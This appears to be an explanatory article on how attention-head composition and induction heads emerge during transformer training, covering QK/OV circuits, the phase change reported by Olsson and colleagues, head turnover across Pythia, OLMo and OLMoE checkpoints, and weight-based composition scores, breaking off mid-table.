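# The emergence of attention head composition during transformer training

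## What it means for one attention head to depend on another

Two attention heads in a transformer compose when the later head uses information that the earlier one wrote, which changes the positions it attends to or the information it passes on. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads move information from one position in the sequence to another. They are arranged in layers, and a large model can have thousands of them.

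Connections between heads form during training, which starts from random weights. The best-understood example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. In its standard form, it works only if an earlier head has recorded, at each token, which token came before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), introduced most of the vocabulary for this subject while analyzing very small transformers at the AI company Anthropic.

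### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability.

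At any depth, the residual stream is just the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions, and a single head usually works with only 64 or 128 of them, so components can write along different directions and leave the others untouched. Two heads can therefore easily share a stream without interacting, and having two layers does not guarantee that a model's heads compose.

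A transformer has attention layers, which consist of heads that run in parallel, and MLP layers, which transform each position separately and so move no information between positions. Elhage and colleagues mostly left out MLP layers because they had made little progress in understanding them, and many later studies of composition also use attention-only models. This is a large omission, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it makes the algebra exact enough to follow by hand.

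Here is what one head does. Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies each $x_j$, for positions $j$ up to and including $i$, by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$$

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. The head then uses two more matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, to work out what it adds to the stream at position $i$:

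$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The four matrices appear only in pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the two are separate, in which the model is run once to save every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. The QK circuits are not needed in the second run, and in an attention-only model the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

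### Three ways to read another head's output

Now take a head in the second layer. The stream it reads has two parts, $x_i = e_i + u_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $u_i$ is whatever the first-layer heads wrote at that position. Substituting this into the attention score gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = e_i^T W_{QK} e_j + u_i^T W_{QK} e_j + e_i^T W_{QK} u_j + u_i^T W_{QK} u_j$$

The term $e_i^T W_{QK} e_j$ compares two raw tokens, so a first-layer head could also compute it. The other three terms exist only because of earlier heads.

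In Q-composition, the later head's query weights act on directions that an earlier head has written to at the position the later head attends from, which is the term with $u_i$ on the left. In K-composition, the key weights act on such directions at the position that might receive attention, which is the term with $u_j$ on the right. The last term involves both. In V-composition, which does not appear in the score, the later head's value weights act on directions an earlier head has written to, so the later head moves information that the earlier head had already moved.

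Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. With V-composition, the two heads act like one new head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two original patterns, so if both heads attend one position back, the virtual head attends two positions back. They often found heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and guessed that virtual heads might already serve that purpose. But in the two-layer model they studied most closely, removing every virtual head barely affected the loss, and K-composition mattered much more.

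The same kind of routing exists in models trained on ordinary language. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that language models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. The paper describes these subspaces as communication channels between layers.

### The induction circuit, step by step

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". When the text is "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". This text has the form A B ... A, where A is "N" and B is "athan", so the model should predict B.

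The circuit begins at B, before the second A appears. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the position just before it and writes a vector at B indicating that the preceding token was A. The residual stream at B now encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. These must lie in different directions, or a later head could not distinguish a token that *is* A from a token that *follows* A. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the written vector as a remapped embedding, meaning the embedding of A after it has passed through the previous-token head's OV circuit.

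At the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes its query from the embedding of A. Its key weights read the "preceded by" directions, which encode A at position B. The query and key match, so the head attends from the second A to B. Its OV circuit then reads the identity of B and adds a vector to the residual stream at the second A, which the unembedding converts into a higher logit for B.

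This is K-composition, and the relevant part of the attention score is short enough to write out. If $e_A$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_{j-1}$ the embedding of the token just before position $j$, then a perfect previous-token head contributes

$$e_A^T \, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, e_{j-1}$$

to the induction head's score for position $j$. For the circuit to work, this number must be large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ, whichever tokens they happen to be. So the product of the two matrices has to act as a test for sameness. Neither head contains that test alone. The previous-token head's OV circuit moves the token's identity into new directions, the induction head's QK circuit maps those directions back, and the two mappings have to agree.

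Elhage and colleagues checked for this in the weights. A matrix that matches like with like tends to have positive eigenvalues, and so does an OV circuit that copies. All the induction heads in their two-layer model scored near the positive extreme for both. The heads also continued sequences of random tokens, which a memorised table of likely word pairs could not explain.

Previous-token heads behave almost exactly as the textbook account describes, but induction heads also do other things. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple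 rule (attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token) avoided only about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. A correction that Elhage and colleagues later made to their own paper is consistent with these results. A software bug had hidden some of the composition in their two-layer model, and the corrected figure shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

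### Why one layer is not enough

Without the previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match against. In a one-layer model, every head reads the residual stream before any other head has written to it, so the key at B depends only on B and perhaps its position, and contains no information about A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes that B and the second A begin with no information in common.

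Two short sequences make the problem concrete. After A B C D A, the right continuation is B. After C B A D A, it is D. In both cases the final token is A, B sits in position two and D in position four. A head in an ordinary one-layer model computes the same query and the same keys for B and D in both sequences, so it must divide its attention between B and D in the same ratio each time. It has no way to prefer B in one sequence and D in the other. (This is an argument about what a single head can attend to. A proof about entire one-layer networks needs more.)

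Catruna and Radoi (2026) found experimental support for this in *Induction in Both Directions*. They trained attention-only models with one, two and three layers and measured how much repeating a sequence of random tokens improved each model's predictions. The improvement stayed near zero in the one-layer models, but the deeper models learned to use the repetition.

This is interesting for the study of training because one-layer models learn the separate ingredients, even though a single layer cannot link them. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be copying heads, whose OV circuits raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. They also found heads in one-layer models that attend mainly by position, including one that attends to the current or the previous token.

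Without that link, a one-layer model relies on what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". These rules are crude because the QK circuit handles the pair A and B while the OV circuit separately handles A and C. A head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Some skip-trigrams look a lot like induction. For example, a tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A one-layer head can then learn to attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". The weights can memorise the connection between "R" and " Ralph" because it is fixed in the vocabulary. An induction head, by contrast, has to handle pairs that occur together only in the current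 text.

A model can still use its context in clever ways without composition. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a simplified version of a known language task. Given a sequence like "John Mary John", the model had to name the person who appears only once. GPT-2 handles the natural-language version with a circuit of several heads that feed into one another, but a one-layer model with two heads solved the simplified version perfectly just by adding the heads' outputs together. The fixed template and small set of six names made the task much easier. Even so, good performance on a task is weak evidence of composition until someone has checked that parallel heads can't solve it.

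### A second route, through position

The previous-token route moves information about A to the key at B. A model could instead leave the key unchanged and change the query. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 do this, using Q-composition and position information.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a later head can use an earlier head's output in a sequence such as A B … A. At the second A, the earlier head attends to the first A and writes that token's position into the residual stream. The later head reads this position into its query and compares it with the positions stored at earlier tokens. The position in the query must also shift by one place so that the head attends to B rather than the first A. Olsson and colleagues describe that shift as a rotation of the position code. This works because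 in a sinusoidal code, which is built from sine and cosine waves, moving one step along the sequence is the same as multiplying by a fixed rotation matrix.

This route still requires two heads in two layers, but the early one is a duplicate-token head instead of a previous-token head. It also works only in models that keep position information in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Anthropic's small models add position information just before computing queries and keys, so it never enters the stream, and models with rotary position encoding lack it there too. This is one reason results about the previous-token head may not carry over to every architecture.

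A head can also need Q- and K-composition together, the fourth term in the expansion above. Some of the models that Catruna and Radoi trained were diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using context from both sides. The embedding at a masked position contains no information about the missing token, so a query built from it has no token identity to match. In these models, first-layer heads write information about the neighbouring tokens into the stream, both at the mask and at the earlier copy of the answer, and the induction heads compare the two. When Catruna and Radoi broke down the attention score in representative induction heads, the largest term was the one where the same first-layer pathway supplied both the query and the key.

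### Measuring heads during training

To find out when any of this forms, researchers need measurements they can repeat many times during a training run. They mostly use three behavioural scores, each with a standard procedure from Olsson and colleagues.

The simplest measure is previous-token attention, which is the average attention a head gives from each position to the one just before it on ordinary text from the model's training distribution. A head that scores near one is a previous-token head.

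The prefix-matching score uses a block of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times. It is the average attention the head gives, from each token, to the token that followed it in earlier repeats. Using random tokens rules out heads that only attend to words likely to come next in normal text. A high score means the head attends where an induction head should, but not necessarily that it copies what it finds there, so Olsson and colleagues also require a separate copying test before they call something an induction head. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but *lowered* the logit of the token they attended to.

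The in-context learning score describes the whole model. It is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The score is normally negative, since more context makes prediction easier, and a more negative score means the model benefits more from the extra context. At −0.4, for example, the model gives the true 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the true 50th, using geometric averages. The choice of 500 and 50 is fairly arbitrary, though Olsson and colleagues found the same pattern with other positions. A bigger weakness is that the score doesn't change when a model improves equally at both positions. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, and the score doesn't measure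 that part.

None of the three measures composition directly. A head that attends to B by using a previous-token head would get the same prefix-matching score as one that does so by using positions. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that prefix matching correlates well with a weight-based test for K-composition with previous-token heads, so the behavioural score is a decent proxy there. The relationship is less certain in larger models with MLP layers, and the more direct approach is to calculate from the weights how strongly one head reads the directions another writes to.

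Researchers compute these scores at checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights saved at particular training steps, or weight updates. Scoring a series of checkpoints produces a curve for each head. If the checkpoints are far apart, a gradual change can look like a jump. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints for each of their small models, one every 50 steps over about 10 billion tokens of training. For their larger models they had only 14 or 15, mostly at doubling intervals.

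At the first checkpoint, the model has no induction circuit. Later heads' weights act on what earlier heads have written, since all heads write to the same residual stream, but the weights are random, so the result is noise. The product of weight matrices that tests whether tokens match in a trained induction circuit is also random at this point. Its eigenvalues are spread evenly on both sides of zero, so it is as likely to penalise a match as to reward one. In every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined, some heads learn to use earlier heads' output later in training. Most of this change happens in a short early window known as the phase change.

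## What training runs show: the abrupt appearance of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues established the phase change by following 34 transformers through one training run each and scoring their attention heads at saved checkpoints. The small models had one to six layers with 12 heads per layer, and only some had MLP layers. The full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. During a short stretch early in training, every model with more than one layer formed induction heads and got much better at using context.

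### Four changes in one window

In the small models, the window falls between 1 and 3 billion tokens of training, and in the large ones between about 2.5 and 5 billion. Before the window, the models' loss is less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. After the window, it is about 0.4 nats lower. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

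The gap then stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. This is odd because most things in machine learning improve gradually and with model size. The change is also visible without choosing two positions to compare. Before the window, predictions mostly stop improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the window they keep improving well past that token.

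Induction heads appear at the same time. The prefix-matching scores of a few heads climb steeply, while those of most heads stay low. Olsson and colleagues set the window using the in-context learning score alone, so the heads' timing is not a product of how they drew it.

The training loss changes too. A loss curve normally falls fast at first and then steadily flattens, but inside the window it steepens for a while before flattening again. Olsson and colleagues call this a bump, although the loss doesn't have to rise, and it is the only place in training where they saw the curve depart from its usual shape. Because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing it. A change large enough to see must affect many ordinary predictions.

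The last change is in which tokens the model is getting better at predicting. At each checkpoint, Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists of losses vary most, and plotted every checkpoint along them. A model traces a path on this plot as it trains. The path turns sharply inside the window, which means the model has started to improve on a different mix of tokens.

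One-layer models form no induction heads, their use of context stays poor, their loss curve has no bump, and their path doesn't turn. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change. We would expect this if the cause needs two layers, as when one head reads another's output. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

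### Which predictions get better and which get worse

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared how well models from the start and end of the window predicted the opening of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences involved repeated text.

"The Dursleys" takes up four tokens, the last of which is "leys", and the phrase occurs several times in the passage. During the phase change, the loss on a later "leys" drops sharply because the model can now complete the name from an earlier copy. But the loss rises on the token after "Mrs" when "Mrs Potter" first appears, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley" and the model now predicts "D".

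The "Mrs Potter" mistake is the more informative of the two examples. A general improvement in the model's English would also help with "leys", but it would not explain why the model gets *worse* at "Potter". A head that looks up what followed "Mrs" last time would produce exactly this error. Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

### Removing heads from the small models

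The systematic evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect on the model. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times in the small models, at points throughout training. Each time, they removed one head and measured the loss on 10,000 texts.

Their main method sets one head's output to zero while holding the intact model's attention patterns fixed, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. The head can no longer contribute to the prediction, either directly or through what later heads copy from it, but it still affects where later heads attend.

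In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For each of the 10,000 tokens, Olsson and colleagues also compared the change in loss over the window with the change caused by removing a head. Removing an induction head pushed the losses in the opposite direction, as though it partly undid the phase change.

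Removing most of the other heads improved the in-context learning score, probably because the damaged model is worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more for context to contribute. An improved score therefore doesn't always mean the model has improved. Two other results remain unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that formed late in training was not an induction head, yet removing it had much the same effect as reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

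With attention patterns frozen, removing a previous-token head still leaves the induction head attending to the right place. These ablations therefore measure the value of what induction heads write, but hardly test composition between the two heads. Olsson and colleagues also ran full ablations, which let the attention patterns change, but their main results rely on the ablations with frozen patterns.

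The ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. An MLP might use the outputs of two heads but work nearly as well with one, so removing either head alone would make both look unimportant. Removing a head can also disrupt an MLP layer that was merely calibrated to its presence. Olsson and colleagues therefore regard the results for these models as only suggestive. They have no ablations for the full-scale models because the computation required grows faster than model size. A bigger model has more heads to remove, and each removal takes longer to evaluate.

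*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, raises a more basic limit, which is that removing a head from a trained model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation produced the ability. Repeating the test at many checkpoints gives better evidence about the cause, but testing the claim properly requires interfering with the circuit's formation, as Olsson and colleagues did with the smeared-key architecture.

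### How much the timing proves

The evidence that the changes happen together is much better for small models than for large ones. The small models have around 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The four smallest full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two curves that rise between the same two distant checkpoints might have risen at quite different times. Olsson and colleagues note that a coincidence is less surprising with only 15 points.

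Having many models also makes the evidence look more independent than it is. All the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual run of text could in principle have triggered a change in all of them at once. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by training another set of small models on internet books alone, and the same phase change appeared.

A further complication is the learning rate, which sets how large each weight update is. Training often begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from a low value. Olsson and colleagues write in their main text that the window does not seem to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. Their technical details are less tidy. In the small models, the warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window. (Weight decay,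 a steady pull of the weights toward zero, changed only at about 5 billion tokens, after the window had closed.)

Warm-up alone can't explain the phase change, because the one-layer models also went through it and showed no such change. But it could affect when the deeper models change, or how suddenly. The observations don't show whether it does, but a run with a different warm-up would test it.

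Induction heads and the improvement might also have a common cause. The model might be learning to link its layers in general, for example, which could produce induction heads along with other new mechanisms that supply part of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues discuss this possibility and rate their timing evidence as correlational for models of every size. The timing makes some connection very likely, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement induction heads account for.

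The flat score after the phase change also doesn't rule out large changes in the model's mechanisms. The model keeps improving at both of the positions the score compares, so maintaining the 0.4-nat gap later in training means beating a stronger baseline, which may require new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore think the case for induction heads is stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

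### The heads change after the ability has formed

Openly released models allow researchers to look for such replacement over much longer runs. Several groups have published checkpoints along with their finished models, including the research group EleutherAI with its Pythia models. These checkpoints are often poorly spaced for studying how heads form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the public Pythia checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as too coarse to follow induction heads as they formed, and its experiments instead used a newly trained 14-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Coarse checkpoints are good enough for changes that happen over hundreds of billions of tokens.

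Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLP parameters on each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. Xu sampled about ten checkpoints each from Pythia and OLMo, and eight from OLMoE.

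The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair A B somewhere and ended with a second A. For every head, Xu measured the attention from the final A to B and divided it by a baseline:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target position}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence and $k$ is the number of target positions, in this case one. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 1×. Xu labelled a head with its strongest type if it scored at least 30× for that type, and counted it as part of the induction circuit if its induction score was at least 50×.

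The printed formula can't be exactly what Xu computed. With 256 tokens its maximum is 255×, yet one OLMoE head ends up at 585× for attention to the first token. Xu probably used a baseline of the attention each head actually gave to the other positions, which shrinks as the head becomes more focused. The two baselines give similar scores near the threshold. Under either, a score of 50× means the head puts roughly a sixth to a fifth of its attention on the one correct position.

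The 50× cutoff came from an experiment on a smaller Pythia model. In the companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed every head that scored above 50×, and the model's accuracy on the induction test fell to zero. In the three larger models, removing the heads above this cutoff produced between 94% and 100% of the full effect. The cutoff leaves out some weaker contributors. Pythia 1B has three heads above 50×, but its fuller circuit has six, with scores down to 30×.

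All three models acquired induction heads early. In Pythia 1B, the head with the highest final score scored 3.9× at 1.1 billion tokens and 172× at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in the main sample. This is compatible with an abrupt change, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show one. It was more surprising that some of the strongest early heads then weakened, and other heads became induction heads much later.

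| Model | Head | Selectivity at formation | Selectivity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | layer 4, head 4 | 172× | 182× |
| Pythia 1B | layer 5, head 7 | 164× | about 50× |
| Pythia 1B | layer 7, head 0 | not in the circuit | 113× |
| OLMo 1B | layer 12, head 8 | 1× | 56× |
| OLMoE | layer 7, head 15 | 165× | 3× |
| OLMoE | layer 6, head 1 | 156× | 1× |
| OLMoE | layer 9, head 8 | 25× | 165× |

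The two OLMoE heads that fell to 3× and 1× had been the model's two most selective induction heads when the circuit formed. They were then far above the 50× threshold, so small fluctuations around it can't explain their disappearance.

Xu measured the turnover with Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both the early and final circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30× to 100×. Pythia and OLMoE lost strong heads, but OLMo lost none. Its overlap is low because heads joined its circuit late.

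### What the faded heads do next

A head can stop attending like an induction head and still contribute to induction. To test whether the faded heads did, Xu removed them both at formation and at the end of training, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

In Pythia, removing the three heads that later faded cut accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points at formation. At the end of training, removing them made no real difference. By then, all three had become attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text regardless of its content.

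Removing OLMoE's faded heads, by contrast, caused a drop of 10.3 points at formation and still caused one of 4.0 points at the end. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token rather than the token after it. In the test sequences, this moves their attention back one position, from B to A, which is enough to lower a head's induction score from 156× to 1×. Removing the layer 6 head alone still caused a drop of 3.1 points. Another faded OLMoE head had become an attention sink, and removing it had almost no effect. So what an individual head becomes seems to matter more here than the type of model.

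Xu concludes that the duplicate-token heads remained inside the induction circuit and now perform an earlier step of it. The ablations show that these heads matter. Removing one OLMoE head that attended to duplicates throughout, and never scored above 1× for induction, also caused a 3.2-point drop. But the evidence for which step they perform is weaker. The standard circuit has no separate step for finding duplicates. The position-based route has one, but it isn't directly available to OLMoE, which uses rotary position encoding. Xu also didn't test whether the induction heads use the output of the duplicate-token heads. The two might contribute to the prediction in parallel, without composing.

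By the end of training, Pythia 1B and OLMoE still pick the right token only 4 to 5% of the time on these artificial sequences, so a drop of 4 points is most of their accuracy. Removing random heads can also shift the result by several points, so Xu compared each final-checkpoint result with the results of removing four to eight sets of random heads.

### Is turnover peculiar to these runs?

Each of the three models was trained only once, so nobody knows whether the same heads would fade in a second run, but they probably wouldn't. In the companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starts on a task that required recalling a code word. All six learned the task, but they used different sets of heads, mostly in the last three layers, though one model relied entirely on the first layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head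 Stability*, compared heads across independently trained language models and found that those in the middle layers varied the most. The heads in the table above are therefore best read as examples of what can happen in a training run.

Turnover itself looks more general, because it also occurs in circuits for other tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that one head in Pythia-160M learned to copy the correct name in a name-completion task after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped copying it at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the overall method for solving the task stayed much the same.

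Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on repeat runs in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects, using Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts. The models had learned this skill by step 2,000 of 143,000, and their accuracy changed fairly little afterwards. Yet none of the eleven models had the same three most important heads at the end of training as at step 2,000.

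A short run may not show any of this. A 124-million-parameter model that Xu examined had five induction heads after 17,600 steps of training, and the same five after another 8,000 steps on a different collection of web text. The small models that Olsson and colleagues studied were trained on 10 billion tokens, a thirtieth as many as Pythia, which may be why the first accounts described induction heads as forming and then staying in place.

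### The trouble with working backwards

A natural way to study how induction heads form is to find them in a finished model and trace them back through its checkpoints. This takes little compute and gives clean curves that rise early and stay high. For these three models, it would suggest that the circuit settles very quickly, since Xu found about two thirds of the final heads within the first 0.3 to 2% of training.

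But this counts only the heads that survived. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation would be missing from the graph. The same mistake would affect causal tests. At formation, removing the heads that later faded lowered OLMoE's performance by 10.3 points, while removing the ones that joined late lowered it by only 1.7. Someone who tested only the late joiners at that checkpoint would conclude that induction had hardly begun, when other heads were already doing it.

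Scoring every head at every checkpoint avoids this problem, and Olsson and colleagues did so for their small models. For the full-scale models, they plotted a sample of 100 heads, weighted toward those with high prefix-matching scores. If those scores came from the end of training, the sample would tend to leave out heads whose scores had fallen by then.

The problem is worse for composition, because a connection involves two heads. An early induction head may have relied on a previous-token head that the final induction heads use less, or don't use at all. Starting from the pairs connected in the finished model would miss that first connection, even though it may be the one that formed during the phase change.

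## Measuring composition in the weights across checkpoints

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not what made it attend there. A high prefix-matching score therefore doesn't prove that an induction head depends on a previous-token head. Plotting both heads' scores over training doesn't prove it either, because two heads that form in the same few hundred steps will have similar curves whether or not one depends on the other.

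Elhage and colleagues use induction heads to show how attention patterns can mislead. An induction head's pattern is informative by itself because it shows which token the head is about to copy. But anyone who looked only at patterns would misjudge the previous-token head, which seems only to look back one place. Gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, can also mislead. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to that token's key barely alter the attention. A gradient-based method can then assign little importance to the preceding token, even though the head attends where it does because of that token's identity.

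The connection itself is in the weights, and researchers can compute it at every checkpoint without running any text through the model.

### The K-composition score

For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix gives the path from one to the other. The K-composition score is the size of this product relative to the sizes of its parts:

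$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product is zero if $h_1$ writes only to directions that the keys of $h_2$ can't read, and large if it writes to the directions they read most strongly. Transposing $W_{QK}$ gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with the OV matrix of $h_2$ gives the score for V-composition.

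The score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it tempting to treat 0 as no composition and 0.1 as a little. But two unrelated heads don't score 0. A vector that points in a random direction has some component along every direction the later head reads. If the stream has $d$ dimensions, then on average

$$\lVert W_{QK} W_{OV} \rVert_F^2 \approx \frac{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F^2 \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F^2}{d}$$

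so the score of an unrelated pair is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, whatever the rank of the matrices. With 256 dimensions, that is 0.063.

A perfectly matched pair doesn't necessarily score 1 either. Suppose both matrices have rank $r$ and a flat spectrum, so that one stretches each of its $r$ directions by $a$ and the other by $b$. Their norms are $a\sqrt{r}$ and $b\sqrt{r}$. If the directions match exactly, the norm of the product is $ab\sqrt{r}$, and the score is $1/\sqrt{r}$. For heads of rank 32, this is about 0.18.

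In a model of this size, the score can rise from about 0.06 at chance to only about 0.18 at complete overlap. If the spectra are flat, multiplying the score by $r$ and squaring the result gives the number of dimensions the heads share. Two random heads of rank 32 share the equivalent of 4 dimensions, and a pair that scores 0.125 shares 16.

Real spectra aren't flat, so scores can exceed 0.18. If a single direction holds half of each matrix's squared norm, and the two directions coincide, the score is at least 0.5 even if the heads share no other directions. A high score can therefore come from a few strong directions that align rather than from many shared ones.

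These reference points also depend on the model. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and heads of rank 64, they are 0.036 and 0.125. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues studied, they are 0.014 and 0.088. The same raw score can therefore be at chance level in one model and well above it in another.

Interpreting a curve of composition scores over training therefore requires two baselines, the score of the same pair of heads at initialization, when the weights are random, and the scores of other pairs at the same checkpoint. Training can push many heads toward the same few directions, perhaps because the embeddings vary most along them, and this would raise scores even between unrelated heads.

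### Reading a direction and matching a token

Even a score well above both baselines shows only that the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. An induction circuit also has to match each token with itself, and the score doesn't measure this, since two heads could overlap completely and still match "Paris" with "Tuesday".

Olsson and colleagues tracked a quantity that tests for this. With $e_t$ as the embedding of token $t$, they took the part of a head's QK circuit that passes through a previous-token head and added up its values for every token matched with itself:

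$$T = \sum_t e_t^T \, W_{QK}^{h_2} \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, e_t$$

This is the trace of a table with one row and one column for each vocabulary token, and it equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues. With random weights, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the trace's baseline is near zero. The trace becomes strongly positive when tokens match themselves. A circuit that penalised matches would have a negative trace, but it could have the same K-composition score as an induction circuit because that score uses norms, which discard sign.

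This weight-based test agreed well with prefix matching in the small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues computed it throughout the training of their small models, with and without MLP layers.

The trace is less useful for working out the order of events because it isn't computed from weights alone. Each trace is scaled by how closely the earlier head's attention resembles that of an ideal previous-token head, so it would rise during training if that attention sharpened while the match between the two heads stayed the same. The trace also wasn't computed for the paper's full-scale models.

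Elhage and colleagues accidentally measured something close to matching. The bug that hid some of the composition in their two-layer model moved one of the four weight matrices in the product from the front to the back, which changes the Frobenius norm but not the trace or the eigenvalues. The norm was then large mainly when the induction head's query came from the same directions that the previous-token head had copied into the key, so their diagram showed the induction circuits very clearly and filtered out most other composition. The distinction between composition and matching matters for studies of training because heads could begin to read each other's output well before they begin to match tokens.

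### Partners that align thousands of steps early

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a single small model. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a public text dataset. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, so the reference points of 0.063 and 0.18 apply.

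Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run into stages using the local learning coefficient, which estimates how much the loss rises under small random changes to the weights. The coefficient is low when the weights can vary in many ways without harming the predictions. A stage ends where the coefficient levels off. They looked for what the model had learned in each stage only after identifying the stages this way.

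| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss (nats) | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | common sequences of three or four tokens |
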